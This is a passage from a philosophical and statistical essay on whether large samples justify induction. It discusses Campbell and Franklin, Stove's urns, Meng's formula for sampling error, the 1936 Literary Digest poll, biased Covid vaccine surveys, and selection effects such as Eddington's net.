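Campbell and Franklin (2004), in *Randomness and the Justification of Induction*, reply that we don't need to know that a sample is fair, only to have no positive reason to think it unfair. Someone drawing from the barrel with 99 red balls need not stir it first. They could decide in advance to take ball number 85, and although this method would pick the same ball every time, they should still expect it to be red unless something suggests that number 85 is the exception. But suppose someone takes 1,000 balls from the top of a different barrel, which holds 100,000 balls, a third each blue, yellow and black. If a reliable person tells them, before they look at the colours, that the top layer is mostly blue, they have a positive reason to doubt that their sample matches the barrel and should be less confident that it does.

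Campbell and Franklin think the sealed room provides reasons of this kind, because the set-up looks like a trick. Even without a trick, whoever filled the room may have tipped in bags of white balls first and black ones afterwards, leaving mostly black balls near the slot. Indurkhya replaced the person with a machine to remove the suspicion of cheating, but Campbell and Franklin find the machine suspicious too. They don't count a mere possibility of bias as such a reason, because the argument's conclusion that the sample *probably* matches the whole already allows for it.

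Williams called the demand for proof of fairness "extortionate and self-contradictory", because nobody could know that a sample matches the domain without already knowing the domain. But the critics were asking only how the sample was drawn. Someone who numbers every farm in a country, writes each number on a ticket and draws 1,000 tickets from a drum knows the draw was fair before learning anything about the farms.

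Campbell and Franklin also challenge their critics to say why a random sample is any better. They compare two arguments:

| With a randomised method | Without one |
|---|---|
| This is a large sample that someone chose by a randomised method. | This is a large sample. |
| Most large samples that people choose by a randomised method match the domain. | Most large samples match the domain. |
| So this sample probably matches the domain. | So this sample probably matches the domain. |

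Both inferences go from "most things of this kind match" and "this is a thing of this kind" to "this probably matches". They argue that if the inference on the left is good, so is the one on the right.

The form is the same, but "most" means different things. On the left it describes what a method tends to produce. A fair draw gives every possible set the same chance, so the share of sets that match is also the chance of drawing one that does. On the right it describes a share of all possible sets of cases, including sets that nobody could collect. Suppose the islander's island has one in a hundred of the world's wells. Of all the possible sets of 1,000 wells, fewer than one in 10²⁰⁰⁰ lie entirely on the island. Every sample she can collect is in that fraction, and the theorem would still be true if none of her samples matched the world.

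Campbell and Franklin would answer that the same is true of ball number 85. Even if a method reaches only a small class of samples, we should expect that class to be about as good as the rest unless something suggests it is worse. Timothy McGrew defends the statistical syllogism in a similar way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates their position with air travel. Given only that the vast majority of flights land safely, a passenger can be confident that hers will. If she has just seen the wheels fall off, she has different premises and so a different argument, but this does not show that the original argument was flawed.

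This is a good defence of the syllogism as a relation between premises and a conclusion. But what a passenger should believe depends on everything she knows, and every passenger knows more than that most flights land safely. So someone who uses the syllogism to decide what to believe has to judge that the rest of what they know makes no difference.

### The partitioned urn

*An Argument By Stove Against Inductive Scepticism* tests the syllogism with an urn of 1,000 balls, 999 white and one black. A partition separates the black ball from the white ones. You know that the ball you are about to take will come from the black ball's compartment. You also have excellent reasons to believe that 99.9 per cent of the balls in the urn are white and that your ball is in the urn, and both beliefs are true. But it would be absurd to be 99.9 per cent confident of getting a white ball.

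Campbell and Franklin can easily accept this, since knowing the compartment is as strong a positive reason for doubt as anyone could have. The example still shows that the step from "most Fs are G" to a reasonable degree of confidence needs a further condition. Campbell and Franklin propose the absence of reasons for doubt, while the critics propose that the reasoner must have good grounds to think every F equally likely to be selected.

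The critics' condition should be that each white ball is as likely to be yours as the black one. Suppose that the balls are numbered 1 to 1,000, and that someone drew the black ball's number from a hat. You are now equally likely to pick any number, but you are still certain to pick the black ball, so equal chances for the numbers are not enough. If you have good grounds to think that each white ball is as likely to be yours as the black one, each of the 1,000 balls has a probability of 1/1,000, and the probabilities of the 999 white ones add up to 0.999. The same reasoning works for samples. If a sample is as likely to be any particular matching set as any particular mismatched one, and 99 per cent of the sets match, then the probability that it matches is 99 per cent.

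The urn also raises the question of which class to use. Your ball belongs to the class of balls in the urn, which is 99.9 per cent white, and to the class of balls in its compartment, which is entirely black. Hans Reichenbach's rule was to use the narrowest class for which there are reliable figures, and here it gives the right answer. The rule works less well with artificial classes, a longstanding problem that Thorn also discusses in *Two Problems of Direct Inference*. Any ball whose colour you have not seen can be put in a class with 99 lumps of coal. At least 99 per cent of that class is black, but this is no reason to think the ball is black.

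The islander's sample likewise belongs both to the class of all large samples of water and to the much narrower class of large samples from her island. Almost all samples in the wide class match the world. She has no figures for the narrow class, because getting them would require comparing the island with everywhere else. Under Reichenbach's rule, she should therefore use the wide class, as Campbell and Franklin would recommend, but whether her method works depends on the narrow one.

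### Ignorance and even chances

In a variant of the urn case, the black ball is still in one compartment and the white balls in the other, but you have no information about which compartment your ball will come from. The chance of a white ball is 99.9 per cent if every ball is equally likely, but 50 per cent if the two compartments are equally likely. You have no evidence for either assumption. You also have no positive reason to expect the black ball, so Campbell and Franklin's standard seems to imply that you should accept 99.9 per cent, which is hard to believe. They could reply that the partition is itself a reason for doubt. But if knowing that a domain has parts is enough to cast doubt on a sample from one of them, the islander also has a reason to doubt her sample, since she knows there is land beyond the sea.

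Under the *principle of indifference*, we should give equal probabilities to alternatives when we have no reason to prefer any of them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, we can often divide up the alternatives in more than one way, and different divisions lead to conflicting probabilities. Someone who knows that a draw was fair has a reason to choose one particular division, but someone who knows nothing about the draw does not.

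*An Argument By Stove Against Inductive Scepticism* describes a philosopher who flies to a newly discovered planet called Yog and collects 250,000 of its million or more birds. She knows nothing about the others, so she treats every set of 250,000 as equally likely to be hers, and concludes that her sample has a 99 per cent chance of matching the planet's whole bird population. Then she imagines an all-powerful demon who makes sure that the birds she meets are unrepresentative. She has no evidence for or against the demon, so if she applies the principle of indifference here too, she should give the demon a probability of a half, and her sample's chance of matching falls to a half or less. Any probability above 1 per cent for the demon contradicts her original figure.

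Campbell and Franklin would dismiss the demon as a bare possibility. They say there are countless such possibilities, which cancel each other out. A dog that fetches balls from a barrel might have learned to avoid red ones, but it might just as well have learned to avoid blue or yellow ones. This reply is reasonable when we are predicting the colour of one ball, but it works less well when we ask whether a sample matches the whole. If half of the possible biases would make the sample 20 points too black and the other half 20 points too white, they cancel out on average, but every one of them produces a mismatch. We can also imagine a friendly demon who makes sure that samples match, but it could raise a probability of 99 per cent by one point at most, whereas the hostile demon could lower it to zero.

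The doubt can also have ordinary causes, such as where or how a person looked. Let k be the probability that such a cause has made the sample a bad match for the whole. Then the probability that the sample matches is at most 1 − k. If k is 10 per cent, that limit is 90 per cent whether the sample has 3,020 members or 250,000, because a larger sample reduces only the risk of an unlucky draw. In effect, Campbell and Franklin recommend treating k as zero until there is evidence to the contrary, while the critics refuse to give it any value without evidence. In most real cases we can estimate k roughly from what we know about similar domains, but then we are relying on experience and not on arithmetic alone.

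### Seeing the colour of the sample

Patrick Maher objected in 1996 to a different step. Before we look at a sample, we can judge how likely it is to match from the proportion of all samples that match, which the theorem gives. But by the time we draw a conclusion about ravens, we have seen the colours in our sample, and they may affect how likely it is to match. Samples from nearly uniform domains match more often than samples from mixed ones. A sample in which every raven is black is therefore more likely to match than one in which about half are, because its domain is probably closer to uniform.

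Stove answered this version of the problem by arguing that the mix of the domain does not matter, because the vast majority of samples of 3,020 ravens match the whole to within three points even in the worst case. But Maher also argued that the colour may have been improbable to begin with. If blue is one of a great many possible colours, we may have good reason to expect few blue things, and a sample with many blue things may then be more likely to be a fluke than a match.

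Scott Campbell replied in 2001 with an example described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A dartboard has 100 spots, 99 of them the same colour, and there are 145 possible colours. You throw a dart blindfolded, then look only at the spot you hit, which is blue. Campbell says you should be very confident that nearly all the other spots are blue, even though blue was improbable beforehand. If all 145 colours were equally likely to be the main one, and any of the rest equally likely to be the odd one, Bayes' theorem gives a probability of exactly 99 per cent that blue is the main colour.

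But suppose that the manufacturer makes only one board in 10,000 mostly blue, and puts a single blue spot on each of the others. The dart still hits the main colour 99 times in 100. The chance that the board is mostly blue and the dart hits blue is 0.0001 × 0.99, or about 0.0001. The chance that the board is one of the others and the dart hits its blue spot is 0.9999 × 0.01, or about 0.01. So if the dart has hit blue, the probability that the board is mostly blue is only about 1 per cent.

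According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ian Hacking distinguished being "usually right" from being "credible on each occasion of use". In this example, someone who always concludes that the board is mostly the colour they hit will be right 99 per cent of the time over many throws. That does not make the conclusion 99 per cent probable when the colour is blue, and with these boards it would nearly always be wrong. The theorem about samples shows that a policy is usually right if the draws are fair. Maher argued that we need prior probabilities for the different ways the domain could be to say how probable the conclusion is in a particular case.

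Campbell might reply that he was assuming no further information about the boards. But as with the urn, there is more than one way to treat the possibilities evenly without it. Suppose that someone draws 3,000 different balls from the million in the room, this time by a fair lottery, and 2,850 of them are black. We could treat every possible number of black balls in the room, from none to a million, as equally likely beforehand. Pierre-Simon Laplace's *rule of succession* then gives a probability of (2,850 + 1)/(3,000 + 2), or about 95 per cent, that the next ball is black. Or we could treat every possible way of colouring the million balls as equally likely. The colour of one ball is then no evidence about the colour of any other, and the probability that the next one is black is 50 per cent. We should expect about 50.1 per cent of the balls in the room to be black, which would put the sample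 off by about 45 points. Even on this assumption, about 99.9 per cent of samples of this size are within three points of the proportion in the room.

Neither the theorem nor fair sampling rules out this second way of reasoning about balls, though nobody uses it and people who did would never learn anything from samples. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Huemer proposes applying the principle of indifference to whatever is most basic in the order of explanation. If a single process coloured all the balls, with some fixed chance of making each one black, we should spread our probability evenly over the possible values of that chance rather than over the finished patterns. This gives the sensible answer, but it assumes that the seen and unseen balls have a common source, an assumption Hume would have asked us to justify.

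### How far the conclusion reaches

The argument works well when the draw is fair and we have no strong prior reason to expect an unusual domain. Millican (1996), in *Hume, Induction, and Probability*, accepts that it supports a conclusion about a whole domain if the sample is drawn at random from all of it. He denies that this justifies induction, because all our samples come from the past and many of our conclusions are about the future. The theorem is about samples drawn from the whole domain, and he thinks it is no longer relevant when all our cases come from one part and our conclusions are about another. We know that our sample includes no future cases, which is a more definite reason for doubt than not knowing how the sample was drawn.

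However, knowing which cases will be in a sample does not always make it unrepresentative. In another example from *An Argument By Stove Against Inductive Scepticism*, a tube holds a row of 100 balls, and you will take the one at the left-hand end. All the balls were white until someone drew a number from a hat and painted the ball in that position black. Your choice is not random, but your ball has a 99 per cent chance of being white because the position of the black ball was chosen at random. Similarly, someone who watches the sun rise on the first 250,000 of the next 500,000 days could have a good sample of all of them, if exceptions were equally likely to fall on any day. To know that they are, we would need to know something about what determines when exceptions occur.

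Exceptions do cluster in many domains. Campbell and Franklin mention swans, which are white in some places and black in others, and voters, whose opinions differ from one suburb to the next. They recommend spreading a sample across the relevant groups in cases like these. But they see no point in measuring the specific gravity of a new substance in several countries, because experience suggests that the laws of physics are the same everywhere. They add that most generalisations from nearby cases, such as those about the colour of grass or blood, have turned out to be true.

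This is sensible advice, but deciding when a local sample is enough requires experience of swans, voters and physics. That is close to Norton's view that inductive support comes from facts about the particular domain. *Direct Inference in the Material Theory of Induction* (2022) proposes combining the two by including Williams's kind of reasoning in Norton's theory.

The argument is also limited to approximate proportions, even when the draw is perfectly fair. A sample of 3,020 ravens that are all black supports the conclusion that at least 97 per cent of ravens are black, but not that all of them are. We can narrow the margin somewhat, but if one raven in a thousand were white, about 5 per cent of samples this size would still contain no white ones. In a domain of a billion, one in a thousand is a million exceptions. The argument therefore could not have supported the islander's belief that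 water *never* freezes, even if her jars of water had come from all over the world.

It might give her the weaker belief that water hardly ever freezes, depending on what else she knows. If she cooks with coconut oil, which is liquid on hot days and solid on cool nights, she has a positive reason to suspect that temperature can turn other liquids solid. By Campbell and Franklin's standard, she should then be less confident about water in colder places. A neighbour who has seen just as much water but has never used the oil could remain confident.

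## How experience becomes unrepresentative and what can correct it

Campbell and Franklin advise trusting a large sample until there is a positive reason to think it unfair. To follow this advice, people need to know what can make a sample misleading and what they could do about it. A sample can differ from its domain because of bad luck in a fair draw, because of a selection effect, because part of the domain never shows up in it, or because the domain changes afterwards. Collecting more cases of the same sort reliably helps only against bad luck.

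Suppose a city wants to know how many of its 200,000 pupils walk to school, and the true share in June is 40 per cent. If it draws pupils by lottery, it might get too many walkers by chance, but it can make this less likely by drawing more pupils. The chance that at least 80 per cent of those drawn are walkers is about one in eighty with ten pupils and less than one in a trillion with a hundred.

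The city might instead put a form online as part of a road-safety campaign, and parents whose children walk might be twice as likely to fill it in. This is a *selection effect*, a link between whether a case has the property and how likely the reasoner is to observe it. Only 40 in every 100 pupils walk, but their parents' doubled response rate means that walkers make up 80/(80 + 60), or about 57 per cent, of the replies. People's own choices can also produce selection effects, as when a diner never goes back to a restaurant after one bad meal. To prevent the effect in its survey, the city would have to pick the pupils itself and follow up with families who do not reply.

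The city might instead have addresses for the old town, where half the pupils live and 60 per cent of them walk, but not for the suburbs across the river, where the other half live and only 20 per cent walk. The suburbs are then an *unobserved region*, a part of the domain from which the reasoner has seen no cases, as cold countries were for the islander. The city will estimate that about 60 per cent of all pupils walk, however many old-town families it asks. To correct the estimate, it needs to survey families in the suburbs.

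Finally, the city might survey a representative sample of pupils in June and use the result to plan for January, when the mornings are dark and only 25 per cent of pupils walk. The city needs a new survey in the winter, or some knowledge of how the weather affects walking.

The table shows the typical error in percentage points (strictly, the square root of the average squared error) for samples of different sizes.

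| | 100 pupils | 1,000 pupils | 10,000 pupils |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair draw, only bad luck to fear | 5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Selection effect | 18 | 17 | 17 |
| Unobserved region | 21 | 20 | 20 |
| Domain changed since the survey | 16 | 15 | 15 |

### Why size does not make up for selection

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng found a formula for exactly how far a sample is from its domain. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derives it as follows. Give every case in the domain a number G, which is 1 if the case has the property and 0 if it does not, and a number R, which is 1 if the case is in the sample and 0 if it is not. Let f be the fraction of the domain in the sample, σ the standard deviation of G, and ρ the correlation between R and G across the whole domain. Then

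sample mean − true mean = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ.

To prove the formula, we write the sample mean as the average of R × G over the whole domain, divided by f, the average of R. Subtracting the average of G leaves the covariance of R and G divided by f. That covariance equals ρ times the two standard deviations, σ and √(f(1 − f)), so dividing by f gives the formula. The proof doesn't assume random sampling or any other role for chance, so the formula holds for any sample whose values are recorded correctly.

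We can test the formula on the newcomer who met thirty friendly dogs in the park. Suppose there are 100 dogs in the area and 80 are friendly. Her sample mean is 1 and the true mean is 0.8. She has met 30 per cent of the dogs, so f is 0.3 and √((1 − f)/f) is about 1.53. The standard deviation, σ, is √(0.8 × 0.2), or 0.4. The correlation between being friendly and being in the park is about 0.33. The product of these three numbers is 0.2, which is the difference between her sample mean and the true mean.

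Random sampling works because it keeps ρ tiny. In a simple random sample from a domain of N cases, ρ averages zero and its square averages 1/(N − 1). In the formula, N then cancels out almost completely, so the error depends mainly on the sample size. But if ρ depends on how people behave rather than on random selection, it need not shrink as the domain grows. If it stays constant, the error relative to that of a random sample of the same size increases with the square root of N.

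Meng's main example is the 2016 American presidential election. Suppose that 1 per cent of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, say how they will vote, that the country is evenly split, and that the correlation between supporting one candidate and answering is 0.005. Since f is 0.01, (1 − f)/f is 99, and the error is 0.005 × √99 × 0.5, or about 2.5 percentage points. A random sample of m people has an average squared error of about 0.25/m, which equals the square of 2.5 points when m is about 400. The 2.3 million answers therefore give an estimate about as accurate as one from a random sample of 400 people.

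A correlation as small as 0.005 between supporting a candidate and answering a survey can arise if 1.05 per cent of one candidate's supporters answer and 0.95 per cent of the other candidate's supporters do. Meng estimated a correlation of about this size for Donald Trump's supporters, who were slightly less likely than other voters to report their preference in a large national survey in 2016.

Someone who treated the 2.3 million answers as a random sample would report a margin of error of less than 0.07 points, and the true value would lie far outside it. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." If only 400 people had answered, with the same bias, the usual margin would be 5 points and would include the true value about five times in six. The smaller survey would be no more accurate, but its margin of error would be less misleading.

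Size does help once a sample covers most of the domain, since the error is zero when the sample covers all of it (f = 1). Meng compares official records covering 80 per cent of a population with a random survey sent to 1 per cent of it, with a 60 per cent response rate. The records give the better estimate unless their correlation between inclusion and the quantity being estimated is more than about 26 times as large as the survey's. If the records cover only half the population, the limit falls to 13 times, and Meng would no longer be confident that they are better.

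Nobody can calculate ρ from the sample alone, because every case in the sample has R = 1 and there are no cases with R = 0 to compare them with. A person can calculate ρ only after learning the true figure another way, for instance from the vote count after an election.

### The Literary Digest poll

A well-known failure of a large sample is the poll that the *Literary Digest*, an American weekly, ran before the 1936 presidential election. The magazine posted about ten million cards, mostly to people listed in telephone directories and car registration lists, and nearly 2.4 million came back. The replies showed the Republican Alf Landon winning 54 per cent of the vote and 370 of the 531 electoral votes. But Franklin Roosevelt won about 61 per cent of the vote and carried every state except Maine and Vermont.

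The editors had good reason to be confident, because their polls had picked the winner of every presidential election since 1916. In their final report, reprinted on the teaching website History Matters, they wrote that the figures were "neither weighted, adjusted, nor interpreted" and described the poll as one "that has always previously been correct".

Among people who chose one of the two main candidates, Roosevelt had 42.9 per cent support in the poll but 62.5 per cent in the election. The sample included about 5 per cent of the voters, so Meng's formula gives a correlation of about −0.09 between supporting Roosevelt and being in the sample. A random sample of six voters would typically have been about as accurate.

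George Gallup, whose much smaller poll had done better, blamed the lists. In the Depression, people with telephones and cars were better off than most and so, he said, more likely to vote Republican. This became the standard explanation in textbooks. Lusinchi (2012), in *"President" Landon and the 1936 Literary Digest Poll*, tested it with a May 1937 Gallup poll that had asked people how they voted, whether they had received a *Digest* card and whether they had sent it back. After adjusting the answers to fit the known election result, Lusinchi found that about 54 per cent of people with a car, a telephone or both had voted for Roosevelt. Landon led only among people who had both.

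The 1937 poll suggests that Roosevelt would have won a poll of everyone on the *Digest*'s list, with 56.6 per cent. But nearly a third of Landon's supporters on the list returned their cards, compared with about a fifth of Roosevelt's. Lusinchi thinks many of Landon's supporters used the *Digest* poll to protest against Roosevelt's New Deal. He attributes 5.9 points of the 19.6-point error to the list (62.5 − 56.6) and 13.7 points to people who did not reply (56.6 − 42.9). In 1988, the political scientist Peverill Squire had used the same 1937 poll but attributed more of the error to the list (11 points) than to non-response (7 points). Lusinchi points out that Squire's calculation was rough and used unadjusted answers.

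Lusinchi's figures are better than Squire's, but they are not very reliable either. Gallup's interviewers had filled quotas instead of sampling at random. Of the people who remembered getting a card, 64 per cent said they had returned it, though the true rate was 24 per cent. Nobody knew how the people who kept their cards had voted, so Lusinchi corrected their answers by the same factors he used for the people who replied. Both he and Squire conclude that the *Digest* would have picked the right winner if everyone had returned their card, and that conclusion depends less on the details.

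The two sources of error need different remedies. Reminders might have helped with the Roosevelt supporters who threw their cards away, but not with voters who were on none of the lists and so had no chance of getting a card.

### Random and stratified sampling

In *Lowell Lecture VII* (1903), Peirce said that induction from a random sample "far surpasses every other in certainty" and can come close to proof. He added that random sampling is possible only with a collection that someone could in principle count through.

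In practice, random sampling requires a list of the domain, or a substitute for one, and access to whichever cases are selected. The islander had no list of the world's wells and no ship to reach them. So someone using random sampling doesn't need to know which features of a case matter, but still needs to know where all the cases are.

Statisticians were slow to accept it. The Norwegian statistician Anders Kiær argued for using samples at meetings of the International Statistical Institute around 1900, but according to *Sample representation in the social sciences*, he saw a good sample as a "miniature population" that investigators could assemble by rational procedures. One such procedure was to pick districts deliberately until the sample had, for example, the same average age or income as the country. A sample chosen this way can match the country on everything the investigator checks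 and still differ from it on what the survey is meant to measure.

In *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method* (1934), the statistician Jerzy Neyman compared deliberate selection with random sampling and recommended *stratified sampling*, in which the investigator divides the domain into groups, or strata, and draws at random within each. This method uses the investigator's knowledge without relying on it completely. *Sample survey theory and methods* credits Neyman with laying the foundations of probability sampling and with showing that stratified random sampling was better than the balanced samples of the time.

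For example, suppose that half of a domain is group A, in which 90 per cent have some property, and half is group B, in which 30 per cent have it. The true share is 60 per cent. A simple random sample of 1,000 has a typical error of about 1.5 points, partly because it may include too many As or too many Bs. Drawing exactly 500 from each group removes that part of the error and reduces the typical error to 1.2 points. Neyman also showed how best to divide the sample between the groups. Group B is more mixed, so it should get about 600 of the 1,000 draws, although here this hardly reduces the error further.

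If the investigator divides the population into groups that turn out to be useless, the sample is still about as good as a simple random one, because the draw within each group is random. If the investigator instead selects the sample deliberately to match the population on certain features, a bad choice of features can ruin the result.

People who call a sample "representative" may have any of these methods in mind, or none of them. William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller surveyed the word's use in articles from 1979 and 1980, and *Statistics and language* reports that they found nine common definitions. Some writers mean that the sample is a miniature of the whole, some that no selective forces were at work, and some that it includes every kind of case. Others use the word as little more than praise. A sample can meet one of these definitions without meeting another. A fair lottery can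 produce a poor miniature by bad luck, and a sample that includes every kind of case can include them in the wrong proportions.

### Weighting

Investigators often cannot redraw a sample. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 people in a sample come from group A and 100 from group B, though each group is half the domain. About 810 of the As and 30 of the Bs will have the property, which makes 84 per cent of the sample, though the true share is 60 per cent. An investigator who knows each group's share of the domain can correct this by *weighting*, which divides that share by the group's share of the sample. Each A counts as 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56 of a person, and each B as 0.5/0.1, or 5 people. The 810 As then count as 450 and the 30 Bs as 150, which gives 600 out of 1,000, or 60 per cent.

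Weighting makes the estimate less precise, because the figure for half the domain depends on only 100 people. The typical error is about 2.3 points, compared with 1.5 for a simple random sample of the same size. This increase is small compared with the 24-point error that weighting removes.

If the sample contains no Bs, weighting cannot help, because there are no observations of Bs to weight. The investigator knows that about 90 per cent of group A have the property and that group A is half the domain, so the overall share could be anything from about 45 per cent, if no B has it, to about 95 per cent, if every B does. Sampling more As would not narrow this range. Without data on Bs, the investigator can narrow it only by assuming something about how Bs resemble As.

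Weighting can also fail when every group is in the sample, because it assumes that the observed members of a group are like the unobserved ones. Suppose that Bs with the property are twice as likely to answer as Bs without it. Then about 46 per cent of the Bs in the sample will have it, instead of 30 per cent. Weighting will give an overall figure of 68 per cent, which is closer to the truth than 84 per cent but still wrong, and the error could not be detected from the weighted data alone.

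The *Digest* could have weighted its results, because its cards also asked people how they had voted in 1932. Chance, Kerr and Palmer, in *Taking the Next Step in Exploring the Literary Digest 1936 Poll*, retrace a correction that the statisticians Sharon Lohr and J. Michael Brick proposed in 2017. About 51 per cent of the respondents who said they had voted in 1932 reported voting Republican, but fewer than 40 per cent of actual voters had. So the editors' own data contained a defeater that they could have seen before the election. The correction counts each former Republican voter as 0.78 of a person and each former Democratic voter as 1.20, with similar adjustments for everyone else. Ten states then change sides, and Roosevelt wins 26 states and 276 electoral votes, just enough to be elected.

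*The Xbox before its time* (2021), a post on a statistics blog, takes this as a reason to teach the poll as an example of what adjustment can do. It argues that every poll of people departs from random sampling, because some people don't reply, and that pollsters should adjust for this while admitting that their adjustments are imperfect. The *Digest* case supports admitting the imperfection at least as strongly as it supports adjusting. Roosevelt won 523 electoral votes, so the corrected forecast was still very far off. Lohr and Brick also tried a method that estimates the relation between earlier polls and earlier results, and it gives him only 22 of the 48 states.

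The 1937 Gallup poll suggests why weighting did not correct more of the error. Landon's supporters were more likely to return their cards whether they had a car, a telephone, both or neither, although some of these groups were too small for reliable figures. Weighting the cards by wealth would have corrected the balance between rich and poor, but each group would still have contained too many Landon supporters. Groups defined by their 1932 vote probably had the same problem.

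### Surveys of vaccine uptake

Eighty-five years later, two very large American surveys overestimated how many adults had received a first dose of a Covid-19 vaccine. Their designers were competent, knew about the *Digest* and took steps to avoid its mistakes. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared both surveys, and a much smaller one, with the official count of doses from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

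| | Delphi-Facebook | Census Household Pulse | Axios-Ipsos |
|---|---|---|---|
| How people were reached | Invitations to a random selection of active Facebook users | Texts and emails to a random selection of households | Post to a random selection of addresses, for a standing panel |
| Typical number of replies | 250,000 a week | 75,000 a wave | 1,000 a wave |
| Overestimate by mid-May 2021 | 17 points | 14 points | 4 points |

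In April, the Facebook survey was only as accurate as a random sample of fewer than ten people. Its margins of error were too small to see on a graph, and the true figure was far outside them. The Axios-Ipsos survey had much wider margins, which included the official figure in 10 of its 11 waves.

Some of the Facebook survey's error arose because its designers weighted for age and gender but not for education or race. People with no education beyond high school made up 21 per cent of the weighted sample in late March, compared with 39 per cent of American adults. They were also less likely to have had the vaccine; in the Household Pulse survey of the same period, 39 per cent had received a dose, compared with 67 per cent of people with postgraduate degrees.

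But the Household Pulse designers did weight their sample to match the country on education and race, and they still overestimated uptake by more than ten points in late May. People who answered must have differed from people of the same education and race who did not. Bradley and colleagues suspect that political allegiance and living in the countryside both contributed. The Census Bureau is not allowed to ask about people's politics, so it could not have weighted for political allegiance.

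The Household Pulse survey also had an unobserved region, because the Census Bureau had a mobile number or an email address for only about 81 per cent of the households on its address list, and nobody in the others could take part. Ipsos recruited its panel by post and gave a tablet and an internet connection to people without internet access. One wave included only 21 of these people, about 1 per cent of the sample, but leaving them out raised the estimate of uptake by half a percentage point. Bradley and colleagues note that such a small group cannot explain most of the difference between the surveys.

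They also tried to separate the effects of recruitment and weighting. They weighted one wave of the Axios-Ipsos survey only by age and gender, as the Facebook survey had been. The resulting estimate was 2 points too high, while the Facebook survey's own estimate for that period was 11 points too high. So most of the difference came from who was in the sample rather than from weighting.

The comparison depends on the CDC's count, which had errors because some states reported late. Bradley and colleagues repeated their calculations assuming the count was 5 or 10 per cent too high or too low, and the large surveys still did badly. They do not claim that small surveys are always better, and two of the three other small or medium-sized online surveys they examined also missed the official figure.

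They do claim that a survey biased on one question is not representative at all, and that its users need some further reason to trust its other answers. This is a stricter sense of "representative" than one that allows a sample to match its domain on one property and not on another. Some of the Facebook survey's other estimates may well have been accurate, but most of its questions had no official count to check them against, so nobody could have known which.

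### When the domain changes

Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912) contains the classic example of a domain that changes. A man feeds a chicken every day of its life, then wrings its neck. Russell remarks that a subtler view of the uniformity of nature would have been useful to the chicken.

Suppose a man feeds a chicken on 299 mornings and kills it on the 300th. If the chicken's belief is about the share of mornings on which it gets food, its sample is excellent, because it has seen 299 of the 300 cases. Its estimate of 100 per cent is wrong by only a third of a percentage point. But the chicken needs to predict the next morning, which no random draw could have put in its sample because it hasn't happened yet. More experience only makes the chicken more confident, so its confidence is highest on the morning it is killed. By Laplace's rule of succession, the probability of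 food the next day rises from 2/3 after one morning to 300/301 after 299.

Somebody could go and check an unobserved region such as the suburbs across the river, but nobody can visit next January. People can instead look for earlier changes of the same kind, or find out what produces the regularity. A farm dog that had lived through several flocks would have a much smaller sample than the chicken's 299 mornings, because it would be counting chickens, but it would know that the man eventually kills them. If the chicken had understood why the man was feeding it, it would have expected the feeding to stop.

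Regular new samples help when a change is gradual or when the first failure is not fatal. Pollsters repeat their surveys every week to catch such changes, and engineers test trained models on recent data to detect what they call distribution shift.

A correction can go out of date too. In 1932 the polling expert Claude Robinson suggested that the *Digest* should subtract the errors of its previous poll, state by state. Chance and colleagues tried this on the old figures. Averaged over the states, the *Digest* had overestimated the Republican share by 4.9 points in 1924, 7.3 in 1928, 0.3 in 1932 and 17.4 in 1936. The method would have worked well in 1928, roughly halving the typical error in the winner's lead. In 1932 it would have corrected far too much, because the bias had almost disappeared. In 1936 it would have changed the predicted winner in only five states, and the poll would still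 have predicted a Landon victory.

Robinson's method predicts the next error from past ones, but the errors changed. Weighting by 1932 votes did better because it used information about the people who returned cards in 1936, so it could capture some of the new bias. It still assumed that, among people who had voted the same way in 1932, those who returned cards and those who didn't would support the 1936 candidates in the same proportions.

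The errors in the vaccine surveys also grew, from a few points in January 2021 to 14 and 17 points in May. Bradley and colleagues point out that this could have happened even if the same sort of people had kept answering. At first, getting a dose depended mainly on whether a person was eligible. Later it depended more on whether they wanted one, and people who wanted one may also have been keener to answer surveys. That would raise the correlation in Meng's formula. Because the errors grew, the large surveys overestimated how fast uptake was growing as well as its level, so users could not rely on them even for the trend.

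From June 2021, AP-NORC weighted its Covid surveys so that the share of vaccinated people matched the CDC's latest count. This removes the error in the surveys' estimates of vaccine uptake, even as uptake changes, but it requires a count of doses from outside the survey. For questions with no such count, such as whether unvaccinated people intend to get a dose, weighting helps only if the unvaccinated people who reply resemble those who don't.

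## Weighing evidence by how it was selected

A pollster can correct a biased sample if somebody has counted the whole population. Without such a count, people can still ask how they came to observe their cases and adjust their confidence accordingly, using Bayes' theorem to work out how large the adjustment should be.

To use it, a person starts with the probability that each hypothesis had before the evidence came in, called its *prior*. They multiply this by the *likelihood*, the probability of getting that evidence if the hypothesis is true. Then they divide each result by the total, so that the new probabilities add up to 1. For a hypothesis h and evidence x,

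P(h | x) = P(x | h) × P(h) / Σ P(x | h′) × P(h′),

where the sum covers every hypothesis under consideration, including h. The total cancels out when we compare two hypotheses, so the new odds between them are the old odds multiplied by the ratio of their likelihoods.

The probability of getting some evidence depends both on what the cases are like and on which cases the person could observe. In *Sampling Assumptions in Inductive Generalization*, Navarro, Dry and Lee give the example of seventeenth-century European ornithologists, who knew of a very large number of swans, all white. Anyone who ignored the possibility that swans vary from place to place would have overestimated how strongly those sightings supported the generalization that all swans are white.

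### Eddington's net

In *The Philosophy of Physical Science* (1939), the astronomer Arthur Eddington imagined a man who studies sea life with a net. Everything he catches is at least two inches long, so he concludes that all sea creatures are. When an onlooker objects that smaller ones slip through the mesh, the man replies that whatever his net can't catch isn't a fish.

Kotzen (2012), in *Selection Biases in Likelihood Arguments*, simplifies the story to a pond that holds either mostly large fish or mostly small ones. Suppose "mostly" means 80 per cent, and a woman catches fish one at a time, throwing each back. If her net holds fish of every size, the probability of catching a large one is 0.8 in the first kind of pond and 0.2 in the second, so a large fish favours the first by 4 to 1. Ten in a row favour it by 4¹⁰ to 1, or about a million to 1. But if small fish always slip through, every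 fish she catches will be large in either pond, so her catch favours neither. Learning about the mesh is a defeater, because it removes the support that the catch seemed to give.

Many nets are somewhere in between. If s(x) is the chance that the net holds a fish of size x, then the likelihood of finding x in the catch is

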